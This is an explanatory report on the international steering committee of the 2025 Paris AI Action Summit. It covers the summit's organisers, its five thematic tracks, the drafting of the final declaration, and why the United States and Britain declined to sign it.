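# The International Steering Committee of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

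## What was the steering committee, and who sat on it?

The steering committee of the AI Action Summit was an international body that advised the French organisers of the summit on artificial intelligence (AI) held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its members represented governments, international organisations, companies, universities and civil society groups. It met five times before the summit opened. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, issued by the Élysée, the French president's office, its aim was to give "high-level guidelines" to the five groups, one for each theme, that worked on the summit's results. The kit's description of the committee is the fullest known, and is three sentences long, with two passing mentions elsewhere.

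A French team answering to President Emmanuel Macron, not the committee, organised the summit. Most of what can be documented about the preparations concerns that team.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Paris was the third summit in a series. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and centred it on catastrophic risks, such as AI helping terrorists to build weapons of mass destruction or future systems escaping human control. *Pour une autorité française de l’IA*, a proposal for a national AI authority from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, reports that 28 countries, including France, promised there to identify and evaluate the risks of AI and to adopt governance measures centred on those risks. A handful of companies also agreed to give governments priority access to their models for safety tests before release.

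South Korea hosted the second summit, which was mostly virtual, in May 2024. Its main product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies made voluntary promises to identify, assess and manage severe risks from their most advanced models. The companies came from the United States, China, France, Canada and South Korea, among other places. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at the time.

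The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* traces three continuing efforts to the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. The first is the set of company commitments. The second is the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The third is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that study and test advanced models. Its ten founding members included France and the European Union.

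France put itself forward as a host early. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 5 February 2025 that Macron had decided on the summit more than a year earlier, after Bletchley Park (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She had given a similar account in July 2024, saying on a podcast that France "volunteered" (Washington AI Network, *Episode 25*, 2024). By her account, Macron decided before the Seoul summit met, and well before any known mention of a steering committee.

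### The French organisers

Macron put Bouverot in charge of the summit in March 2024, according to a handbook from AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association. Other records are consistent with that date. One of Macron's aides phoned her with the offer while she was finishing a report on French AI policy for a government commission that she co-chaired with the economist Philippe Aghion. The commission delivered the report, which made 25 recommendations, to Macron on 13 March, according to *Report proposed by the government's AI commission* (2024), a notice from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. Her new title was special envoy of the president, and the post was unpaid.

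Her career had been mostly in telecommunications. The World Economic Forum's short profile, *Anne Bouverot*, lists twenty years at the operator Orange, then terms as director general of the GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile operators, and chief executive of Morpho, a digital identity and security company. She also had a doctorate in AI from the École normale supérieure in Paris, whose board she chaired by the time of the summit. The Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot* still lists her as Macron's special envoy for AI in 2026.

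France explained how the work was organised in a note to its EU partners, the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), dated 26 November 2024. Bouverot conducted the preparation, and five thematic envoys supported her. Each envoy led one track, meaning one of the summit's five themes, and worked with a contact group of governments, companies, researchers and civil society bodies. The press kit names all five:

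| Thematic envoy | Track |
|---|---|
| Martin Tisné | Public interest AI (data, tools and models built as shared resources for social benefit) |
| Sana de Courcelles | Future of work |
| Roxanne Varza | Innovation and culture |
| Guillaume Poupard | Trust in AI |
| Henri Verdier | Global governance |

Verdier was already in the foreign ministry as France's ambassador for digital affairs. *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, a notice from the Indian government's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, lists him under that title.

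A secretariat, in place by the summer of 2024, organised the meeting and its communication. In an administrative order, *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024* (2024), the Ministère de l'économie lent it a senior official, Vincent Divry, as a part-time budget adviser from 22 July. The order still called the event a summit on the "sécurité" of AI, a French word that covers both safety and security. This was apparently an older name, as Bouverot called it an "AI action summit" on a podcast in Washington the day after the order.

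The Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs coordinated the other French ministries and public bodies that contributed to the content and programme. At least three French groups therefore helped organise the summit: Bouverot and her envoys, the secretariat, and the foreign ministry. There is no record of how they divided decisions or which of them chose the committee's members.

Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, spoke for the government about the summit, but no known source lists her as a member of the committee or describes her as having any authority over it. Euronews (2024) reported on 23 September 2024 that Chappaz, then head of the government's start-up body La French Tech, would become secretary of state for AI and digital affairs. By then, Bouverot had already been at work for six months, and the contact groups had been at work since June.

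On 15 January 2025, after a cabinet meeting, Chappaz announced that India would co-chair the summit and named some of the expected guests, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She also travelled abroad before the summit, and on 18 March 2025 she told deputies that researchers, entrepreneurs and members of foreign governments had said they wanted to rally to the French vision of AI. The record of that hearing, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), gives her title as minister delegate. By December 2025 she had left the government and was ambassador for AI and digital, according to the Indian government's press service (Press Information Bureau, 2025).

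### Size and members

Two French offices published different figures for the committee's size, and neither explained the difference. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025), a web page dated 22 January, gives "some 30 countries and international institutions". The Élysée's press kit, published about two weeks later, gives "some 40", as does an Élysée text of 7 February that IEU Monitoring (2025) republished.

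The committee may have grown in the last weeks, which would fit the dates of the two documents. Their figures for contact-group participants are evidence against this. The ministry's page gives more than 800 and the later press kit more than 700, but if the press kit were just more up to date, both of its figures should be higher. The ministry revised its page as late as March 2026, so it may have corrected the participant figure without updating the committee's. The two offices may also have counted differently, or rounded an intermediate number in opposite directions. The record supports only a range of thirty to forty members.

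The "some 40" in the press kit counts only countries and international institutions. The committee also included representatives of academia, the private sector and civil society. No source gives their number, so the committee's total size is unknown.

No full list of the committee's members has been found. One may well exist, since the summit's website listed the members of the contact groups. The press kit directs readers to those lists but not to one for the committee.

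Three members have a source behind them:

- India, which the press kit describes as "a member of the steering committee".
- Australia, whose Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that the country "was part of the steering committee and working groups that led the summit outcomes".
- The European Commission, which, according to the press kit, contributed to the work within both the committee and the contact groups.

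The passage on the Commission also mentions "its Member States", without naming any. Probably some EU countries sat on the committee and others did not, but this is an inference, and it does not show which ones did. All 27 member states, with the Commission, India and Australia, would make 30 members. That is the foreign ministry's whole count, and it would leave out every government in Africa and the Americas, yet France told its EU partners in November 2024 that the committee had representatives of governments "from all continents". Even with 40 places, only about ten would be left for the rest of the world and every other international organisation.

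The same caution applies to countries that were close to the preparations. Chappaz told deputies that Britain had been heavily involved in the preparatory work, which could mean the committee, the contact groups, or ordinary diplomacy. Bouverot said on the podcast that she had met representatives of Nigeria, South Korea, the Netherlands and India at the United Nations in July 2024, and she was in Washington that week to see American officials. In December she received a South Korean official at the foreign ministry in Paris. As hosts of the two earlier summits, Britain and South Korea would have been natural members, but no source found so far lists Britain, South Korea, the United States or China as a member.

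The signatures on the summit's final declaration don't identify the committee's members either. About sixty countries signed, more than could have sat on the committee even by the higher count, so many signatories must have been outside it. A country on the committee could also have declined to sign.

There are no confirmed names for the companies, universities or civil society groups on the committee. This matters more than the missing governments, because it is impossible to tell from anything now available whether AI developers had a larger voice than, say, trade unions or safety researchers.

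### India's place

India held several roles at once, and they are easy to run together. It co-chaired the summit. It was a member of the steering committee and of all five contact groups. In addition, it co-chaired one of those groups, the one on global governance, through Abhishek Singh of its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, who shared the work with Verdier. Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, counted 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations in the group, and said it had met for seven months. (The 29 states look temptingly like the foreign ministry's "some 30", but this was a separate body with its own task.)

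No source found says that India co-chaired the steering committee, and the press kit gives a fair reason to think it did not. One sentence there lists India's roles in the preparation, calling it a "member" of the committee and the five groups but using "co-chairing" only for the governance group. If India had also co-chaired the committee, that sentence would have been the place to mention it. No source found states who did chair the committee. Bouverot is the most likely candidate because France's note to its EU partners describes her as regularly updating it, but a person can report to a committee without chairing it.

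India's role as co-chair was announced on 15 January 2025, less than four weeks before the summit. Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025), an AFP report, quotes Chappaz saying that the summit "will be co-chaired with India". France's note of November 2024 had described the summit's purpose, method and programme without mentioning India. Ten days after the announcement, officials and experts from the two countries held a closed-door roundtable at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru on a "roadmap" for the summit. The Embassy of India, Paris' *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) records that Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the summit with Macron and gave the opening address of the leaders' session on 11 February.

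India may have joined the preparations before January. Bouverot was already meeting Indian representatives in July 2024, and the press kit describes India as "fully involved" in the preparation. It is not known when India joined the committee or when Singh began to co-chair the governance group. The safest reading is that India took part in the preparations first and received the title afterwards, although a late invitation followed by quick entry into every group would fit the same evidence.

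France's reasons for inviting India are less clear, because no French official is on record explaining the choice at the time. The press kit contains only the remark that "France is not going to the Summit alone", but the surrounding pages suggest a motive. The organisers wanted to include countries that earlier AI diplomacy had left out. By their count, 119 countries took part in none of the major international AI initiatives, and only seven took part in all of them. They also described strong demand from emerging and developing countries for access to AI services and skills. India, as a large emerging country with its own technology industry, was an obvious partner for a summit with those aims.

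Bouverot came closer to giving a reason for the partnership in a November 2025 interview, The Tribune's *India, France need "to get AI developed in a way that is* (2025). She argued that the two countries should work together on AI that reflects their own cultures, since most systems reflect a limited range of cultures. But she was speaking nine months after the Paris summit, when India was about to host the next one in New Delhi in February 2026, so the interview is good evidence of what the partnership had become by then and weaker evidence of why Macron's team sought it.

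## How did the five tracks work, and what did the committee do for them?

The contact groups did most of the collective work on the summit's results. They started in June 2024, each under its thematic envoy, and their members proposed "deliverables", the diplomatic term for things a summit can announce at its end, such as a fund, a study or a pledge. By 26 November, when France described the process in a note to its EU partners, the groups had submitted suggestions on all five tracks. France had also named three priorities that "could be the three main deliverables": a global platform to help countries build AI capacity, a package of information, standards and investment for environmentally sustainable AI, and a clearer and more inclusive system of global governance.

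Those priorities stayed almost unchanged. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' memo *L’intelligence artificielle* (May 2025) counts about sixty deliverables and groups them under three aims that closely match the November list. The main choices therefore seem to have been made more than ten weeks before the summit opened. There is no record of who made them or what happened to the suggestions that failed. The envoys most likely chose among the suggestions, under Bouverot, because they coordinated the groups and she ran the whole preparation.

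Proposals also came from outside the groups. The Paris Peace Forum ran a call for public interest AI projects and selected about 50. The envoys toured foreign capitals, the organisers held five civil society meetings with more than 500 organisations, and 11,000 people took part in an online consultation. With so many sources, it is hard to trace a particular result to one group, let alone to the committee.

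Even a government with a seat in every group did not necessarily know the agenda. On 14 October 2024, four months after the groups had started, the British minister Feryal Clark told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that Britain belonged to all five and that the government would share details of France's plans "as and when they become available" (Clark, 2024). Ministers' answers are guarded, and Clark may have known more than she said.

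### Guidelines or updates?

French documents describe the committee's role in two ways. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* refers to "high-level guidelines", which implies that the committee's members set the broad direction and the groups worked out the details. In the November note, Bouverot "regularly updates" the committee, which suggests a more passive role, since people who receive updates can object, but usually only after others have done the work.

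Both descriptions could be true. Bouverot might have opened each meeting with a progress report, listened to the members and passed their comments to the envoys as guidelines. Many advisory boards work like this, and it is probably the best guess, but it would be a weaker role than the word "steering" suggests. Neither document mentions a vote, a veto or any power to approve the groups' proposals. The press kit, which dates from after the fifth meeting, gives the committee's aim but no example of a guideline.

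Other descriptions suggest a more advisory role. The foreign ministry wrote on its summit web page that the event would "draw on the expertise" of the committee. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources made the strongest claim, that the committee and the working groups "led the summit outcomes". But it credited the two together, and Australia, as a member, had some reason to make the work sound important.

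The only known first-hand account by a member is a blog post from just after the summit, Partnership on AI's *AI Action Summit: Where Do We Go From Here?* (2025). Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil society groups, so the post's author is the fourth known member and the first known from outside governments and international institutions. The author served on the committee "under the impressive leadership" of Bouverot. This is the closest thing to confirmation that she chaired it, although the phrase could refer to her leadership of the summit as a whole. According to the post, advice on the five themes came from "regular working group consultations and open calls for ideas", but the post doesn't describe what the committee discussed or decided.

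No dates, agendas or minutes of the five meetings have been found. The committee existed by late November 2024 and had met five times by early February 2025. If it began in June with the contact groups, it met about every seven weeks. The starting date matters more than the frequency because guidelines from June could have shaped the proposals from the beginning. If the guidelines came in December, they would have reached the groups after France had named its three priorities.

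The three governmental members known by name also took part in contact groups, so evidence that one of them had changed a result would not show whether that member acted through the committee or a contact group.

### The size of the groups

The press kit gives a figure for each track, but in different units:

| Track | Participants |
|---|---|
| Public interest AI | More than 200 people |
| Future of work | Almost 40 representatives of governments, employers, unions, companies and academia |
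| Innovation and culture | More than 150 organisations in 20 countries |
| Trust in AI | More than 20 states, the European Commission, major international organisations, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies |
| Global governance | 70 partners |

The 150 organisations may have been consulted rather than being members of the innovation group, since they appear in a passage on sustainable AI as bodies whose "needs and viewpoints" the work had identified. The figure of 70 for global governance may also include people whom the group only consulted, since the co-chairs' own breakdown by type of member adds up to 52.

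### Public interest AI

Tisné's track had the clearest product, a proposed global platform to incubate shared datasets, open models and tools that any state or organisation could reuse. The track responded to three complaints about how AI was developing: a growing gap between those who control the technology and those who use it, the concentration of progress in a few private companies, and missed chances to address problems such as cancer because data were scarce and public-minded projects were scattered. *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the aim as building "critical open public infrastructure" for AI.

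The contact group met three times between June 2024 and the summit. Two hundred people can do little joint drafting in three meetings, so a smaller group probably did most of the design.

The platform became Current AI, a foundation based in Paris that launched on 11 February 2025 with $400 million. (The foreign ministry's memo gives the amount as 400 million euros, probably by mistake.) Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) lists the main philanthropic funders as the Omidyar Network's AI Collaborative and the MacArthur, Patrick J. McGovern and Ford foundations. Ten governments, including Germany, Chile, India and Nigeria, signed a charter supporting it. The declaration, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, welcomed the project under the name "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator".

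Current AI makes grants and has no regulatory role. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*, the money would go to three areas: data (wider access to locally relevant datasets in fields such as health care and education), openness (open standards and tools), and accountability (ways to audit AI systems and keep them under public oversight).

The founders had hoped for much more than $400 million. At the Assemblée nationale hearing on 5 February 2025, the chair, Bruno Fuchs, recalled that Bouverot had recently spoken of a foundation with €2.5 billion over five years. In July 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* a similar target, in dollars, and total commitments of just over $400 million, including €100 million from France. After seventeen months, the foundation had commitments for about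 a sixth of its target and seems to have raised little beyond its launch money.

It had also only just started to spend money. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, who earlier ran AI strategy at Firefox maker Mozilla, wants it to build a "public option" for AI, free to anyone, as the early web was. Its funders include Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce. Stanciuc quotes Bdeir as insisting that the funders are not investors, meaning they expect no financial return. The track produced an institution, but it is too early to tell whether that institution can do what the contact group wanted.

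### Future of work

De Courcelles's group was much smaller. It wanted employers to introduce AI through "social dialogue", the French and European term for regular negotiation between employers and workers' representatives. It also wanted better measurement of AI's effects on jobs and of algorithmic management, where software assigns and monitors people's work, because governments had little shared evidence on either.

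Its main result was a network of observatories that connects national, international and private bodies studying these effects. *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, lists the network among the declaration's announcements. Australia joined the network and describes it as a voluntary platform for exchanging knowledge and building skills. The network can publish findings and compare methods, but nothing known about it suggests that it can require employers to provide data. The French labour ministry took over the follow-up and was running webinars on AI at work by May 2025.

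A pledge on trustworthy AI in the world of work accompanied the network. Companies that signed it promised to invest in their workers, train them and protect their privacy. The pledge also covers "data enrichment" workers, who label and clean the data AI systems learn from, often in poorer countries and for low pay.

Partnership on AI, a committee member, reports that its guidelines on data enrichment and shared prosperity informed the pledge. This is the organization's own account, and it does not say that the guidelines reached the drafters through the committee. The guidelines were published, so the drafters could have read them without any meeting.

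### Innovation and culture

Varza's track had the widest brief. It was to speed up the use of AI by organisations of all kinds, encourage data centres and databases, defend copyright and payment for creators, and support reliable journalism. The press kit also lists sustainable AI under this heading, so the track may have produced the Coalition for Sustainable AI. Bouverot told deputies that the coalition was one of the summit's two concrete initiatives, along with the public interest foundation.

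The coalition's launch document makes this doubtful. The French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's *Lancement d’une coalition mondiale pour une intelligence artificielle durable* (2025) credits the ministry, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for communications technology), but mentions neither Varza nor the track. The foreign ministry's memo also credits the ecology ministry with initiating and leading the coalition, and it treats sustainable AI as a separate strand. The track may have supplied contacts and consultation, but the record suggests that the ecology ministry built the coalition.

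The coalition began with 91 partners, including the chip maker Nvidia, the French AI developer Mistral, China's Baidu, and the governments of ten countries, among them Britain and Kenya. India, the summit's co-chair, was not one of the ten. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI were also missing, which is a serious gap for a coalition concerned with AI's energy use.

Its practical work was mainly about measurement. Estimates of AI's environmental impact are hard to compare if companies count different things, for instance if one counts only the electricity a model uses and another also counts the manufacture of its chips. Experts from three standards bodies, ISO, ITU and IEEE, had been meeting since October 2024 to coordinate their methods. Their roadmap called for common indicators based on life-cycle analysis, which counts impacts from manufacture to disposal. The International Energy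 Agency also launched an observatory to track AI's electricity use and the ways AI might save energy.

By May 2025 the coalition had nearly 140 partners and 14 countries, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs. No later count is available, and it is unknown whether its partners have changed how they report or use energy.

The cultural half of the track produced less. In its November note, France had promised discussions on paying for cultural data used to train AI, and the press kit called for the summit to reaffirm respect for copyright. The foreign ministry's list of main results doesn't mention either.

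### Trust in AI

Poupard's track continued the subject of the two earlier summits. According to the press kit, the Bletchley Park summit had started work on a scientific consensus about the risks, and Paris was to add technical tools that anyone could use and common standards to unite countries around high levels of safety and security. The planned results dealt with AI and cyber security, serious risks from malicious use, and the manipulation of information. The kit's account of the track does not mention loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts outside human control and nobody can correct it.

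This track also covered the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had made in Seoul. The summit would be an opportunity to "take stock" of these commitments, but not to ask for stronger ones.

Australia's industry department puts more emphasis on safety. It describes the track as an effort to improve what the Bletchley and Seoul summits had set up, including the network of safety institutes, which held its second meeting during the Paris summit. A half-day exercise planned for 11 February was to take 250 to 300 AI developers and cyber security experts through simulated attacks and failures involving AI systems.

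The track therefore kept the older safety work going, but no known source shows that it produced a new institution on the scale of Current AI. None of France's three priorities from November was specifically about safety. Part of the safety agenda moved to another track, since the foreign ministry lists safety tools among what Current AI would fund. Whether one track in five was enough for safety is a separate dispute, but the committee cannot simply be blamed or credited for the track's results, because there is no record of it giving Poupard's group any guidelines.

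### Global governance

Verdier and his co-chair, Abhishek Singh, faced a cluttered field of AI governance initiatives. Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry, told deputies that states, companies, charities and international bodies had launched more than 300 of them. The organisers did not want to replace these with a single new body, so the group first set out to map them.

According to the closing statement by Singh and Verdier, the group took "governance" to include codes of conduct, voluntary commitments, shared good practice and open standards as well as regulation. It listed the issues that a complete system would have to cover, to find which ones get too little attention and which ones several bodies deal with at once. It then asked the main international organisations and regional or multi-party initiatives to describe their work.

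At the centre of the map are five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

These are essentially the headings of the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, adopted in 2019. The map also covers linguistic diversity, the structure of the AI market, democratic access to the technology, and social effects such as changes to work. It gives public infrastructure, open standards and skills as much weight as legal texts.

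The group agreed on less than this breadth might suggest. Its discussions of how different countries' standards and policies could work together were "inconclusive". The co-chairs themselves concluded that the world needs a designed system of AI governance, but they admitted that the group had not properly debated the question.

They also decided not to publish the review of existing initiatives, which they called the AI Governance Framework. Each organisation had described itself, and the rapporteurs had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check the descriptions. They left the document to group members, the organisations concerned and the officials carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology from September 2024. This was defensible, but outsiders can see which issues the group considered important but not which institutions were dealing with them.

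The governance track's second result, according to the foreign ministry, was an informal ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on AI, an existing 44-member forum where governments and experts cooperate. Seven countries, including Morocco, Rwanda and Cambodia, said they were interested in joining, a modest step towards including countries that had been outside such forums.

Singh and Verdier do not mention the steering committee, although India sat on it. One line in their statement may reflect direction from above. They write that "it was made clear from the outset" that governance did not always mean regulation, but they do not say who made it clear. Such a broad instruction would fit the phrase "high-level guidelines", but Verdier or Singh could just as easily have given it at the group's first meeting.

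## How was the declaration written, and why did the United States and Britain not sign?

No known source shows that the steering committee wrote, saw or approved a draft of the declaration, which was the one result of the summit that governments had to agree on together. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes no role for the committee in the declaration.

### Drafting

No official account names the drafters. The French organisers most likely wrote the declaration, since France ran the preparations and the Élysée issued the text. The Élysée's French version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), ends with a note that it is a translation, so they apparently worked in English.

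The best record of the negotiation is the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025). It reports that EU governments authorised the European Commission on 2 December 2024 to negotiate the summit's non-binding statements. The Commission presented drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the delegations could discuss them and comment in writing. The Austrian Parliament's register entry, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People* (2025), lists comments from Austria on 31 January.

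The Commission submitted the final version on 4 February. The next day, the Council of the European Union's *WRITTEN PROCEDURE to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set a deadline of noon on 6 February for governments to vote yes or no. The Council's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2025) records that the deadline was extended twice and that all of them had voted in favour by that evening. Italy added that it would decide later whether to join the public interest AI platform, because too few details were available.

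A draft dated 30 January had leaked by then, and the AI policy newsletter Transformer reproduced it in *Leaked*. The draft's main text matches the published declaration almost word for word, except that it leaves the number of participating countries blank. According to the Council's note, feedback from the delegations led to changes in the final version. If so, nearly all of those changes must have come from the first two meetings, because the main text was in place the day before the third.

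France published a text that differed by one sentence from the version its EU partners had approved. The approved version, which the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces with a small change to the title, refers to work on "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The leaked draft and the published declaration instead take note of discussions in international forums. The global governance group produced the mapping, and its co-chairs kept part of it unpublished. That may be why the reference disappeared, but nobody has explained the change.

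Governments outside the EU also gave input. Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) reports that the Biden administration, which left office on 20 January, gave input on the statement. It is unknown how such input reached the drafters. The committee may have discussed a draft at one of its five meetings, but its best-documented members, India and the Commission, did not need the committee to give input, because India co-chaired the summit and the Commission was negotiating for the EU.

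### The text

The declaration has six numbered paragraphs. The first calls AI "a major paradigm shift" and sets out three principles: science, solutions (with a focus on open AI models) and policy standards. The second commits the signatories to an approach open to many kinds of participants and stresses the need to help developing countries build AI capacity.

Paragraph 3 is the longest. After acknowledging existing work by the UN, the OECD, the G7 and others, the signatories list six priorities:

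- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- keeping it "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration;
- using AI in ways that benefit workers and labour markets;
- making it sustainable "for people and the planet";
- coordinating international governance.

The signatories then welcome initiatives from the summit's tracks: the public interest AI platform, the International Energy Agency's observatory on AI and energy, and the network of observatories on work. None of this commits a signatory to spend a particular sum or change a law.

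Paragraph 4 deals with governance. The signatories support two bodies planned under the UN's Global Digital Compact, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, and call for existing efforts to avoid duplication. Intellectual property, which the organisers had promised to make a key focus of the summit, is mentioned briefly here in a list of subjects for "global reflection". Paragraph 5 covers trust and safety, and paragraph 6 covers upcoming meetings, including a summit in Kigali and the 2025 World AI Conference.

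A footnote limits the whole declaration to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so it does not cover military AI.

### Safety and earlier promises

The paragraph on safety is three sentences long. The signatories agree that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic usage, "note" is weaker than "welcome", and the signatories do not promise to check whether companies kept those commitments. They end the paragraph by promising to continue work on transparency and on "the risks of AI to information integrity", which in practice means false or manipulated information. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the English text.

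The Bletchley Declaration was much more specific. In the passages that Transformer quotes for comparison, governments acknowledged that AI "poses significant risks", said that some of the danger came from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and promised "risk-based policies". The Paris text has no equivalent, although France had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

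In a ministerial statement at the Seoul summit, governments agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks from advanced models would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the French summit. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the EU signed the statement, including France, India, Britain and the United States. The Paris declaration contains no thresholds, no mention of the proposals and no new date for them.

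### Signatories

The corrected French list and the one published by the Prime Minister of Canada both have 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission.

| Region | States |
|---|---|
| European Union | All 27 member states |
| Other Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia | Armenia, Kazakhstan, Monaco, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Ukraine, Vatican |
| Asia, the Pacific and the Gulf | Australia, Cambodia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand, United Arab Emirates |
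| Africa | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa |
| Americas | Brazil, Canada, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay |

An earlier English version, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries. Of these, 58 are for states, the same number as in the corrected list, but only because it lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. The other fifteen are organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the AI company Hugging Face and Partnership on AI, the nonprofit that sat on the steering committee. The corrected list is headed "signatory countries" and keeps only two of the organisations, the EU and the African Union Commission.

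Press and think-tank counts vary too. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64. Late signatures could explain the higher figures, since the Élysée said on the day that more countries might join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). *AI Action Summit*, from the Paraguayan digital rights organisation TEDIC, names eight Latin American and Caribbean signatories that appear on neither official list, including Argentina, Colombia and Jamaica, and dates six of those signatures to the day after the first group signed. Without an official list that includes them, 60 is the safest number.

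Six of the 27 countries that signed the Seoul ministerial statement are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Britain and the United States. Britain and the United States refused publicly. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused, but does not name them. The other four missing countries may be among them, or they may have stayed away or not got round to signing.

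### Britain's refusal

The fullest official explanation is a written answer that Lord Vallance, a British minister, gave to Parliament on 26 February 2025. He said that Britain had worked "incredibly closely" with the French team and agreed with much of the declaration, but the government felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". He did not answer the part of the question that asked whether ministers would suggest amendments.

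The answer added no detail to what a government spokesperson had said two weeks earlier, on 11 February, and used nearly the same words. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported the earlier statement.

The security complaint has a clear basis in the text, which contains nothing about AI helping people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A declaration limited to civil uses of AI could still have covered those dangers, as Bletchley's did. The governance complaint is vaguer. It may refer to paragraph 4, where the signatories want existing efforts to fit together but make nobody responsible for this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with.

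Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. Downing Street denied this, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest", and pointed out that Britain had signed other summit agreements, on sustainability and cyber security. But heise online's *AI summit in Paris* mentions reports that the British government saw little point in a joint declaration without the leading AI nation. Both motives could have played a part, because Britain did disagree with France over security, and signing without the United States would have hurt Britain diplomatically.

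### The American refusal

The United States gave no official reason for not signing, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. Vice President JD Vance's speech to the leaders on 11 February is the closest thing to an explanation, although it was a general statement of policy.

Vance told the audience that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. In the transcript published as Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he made four main points:

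- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner.
- "Excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship.
- The administration would pursue growth in ways that helped workers.

He attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He said the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", but he also asked for international rules that would foster AI development instead of strangling it.

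Politico reported, according to heise online, that the Americans disliked the declaration's language on "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. CSIS says they also objected to its emphasis on multilateral cooperation. The Times reported, according to RUSI, that Washington had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity), AI's environmental effects or the UN.

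The published declaration repeatedly mentions the environment and the UN, so it did not meet those two conditions. It does not mention existential risk, but this doesn't prove that American pressure removed the topic. The topic was already missing on 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office, and the drafts from before the change of administration are not public.

There were signs of trouble before Vance's speech. Axios reported on 10 February that the United States was unlikely to sign the draft as it stood, and Transformer had predicted the same problem the week before. The organisers kept the wording anyway. They may have judged that a text acceptable to Washington would leave out too much that everyone else wanted.

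No source confirms that the United States or Britain sat on the steering committee, so their refusal to sign does not show whether a seat there committed a government to the result. Britain did belong to all five contact groups and still did not sign, which shows that taking part in the preparations did not commit a government to signing. The committee's known governmental members, India, Australia and the EU, all signed, but they are too few to show that the whole committee agreed on the text.

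### Criticism of the text

TEDIC objected that governments negotiated the declaration among themselves without first consulting civil society and academia, and that they ignored the UN's methods for involving such groups.

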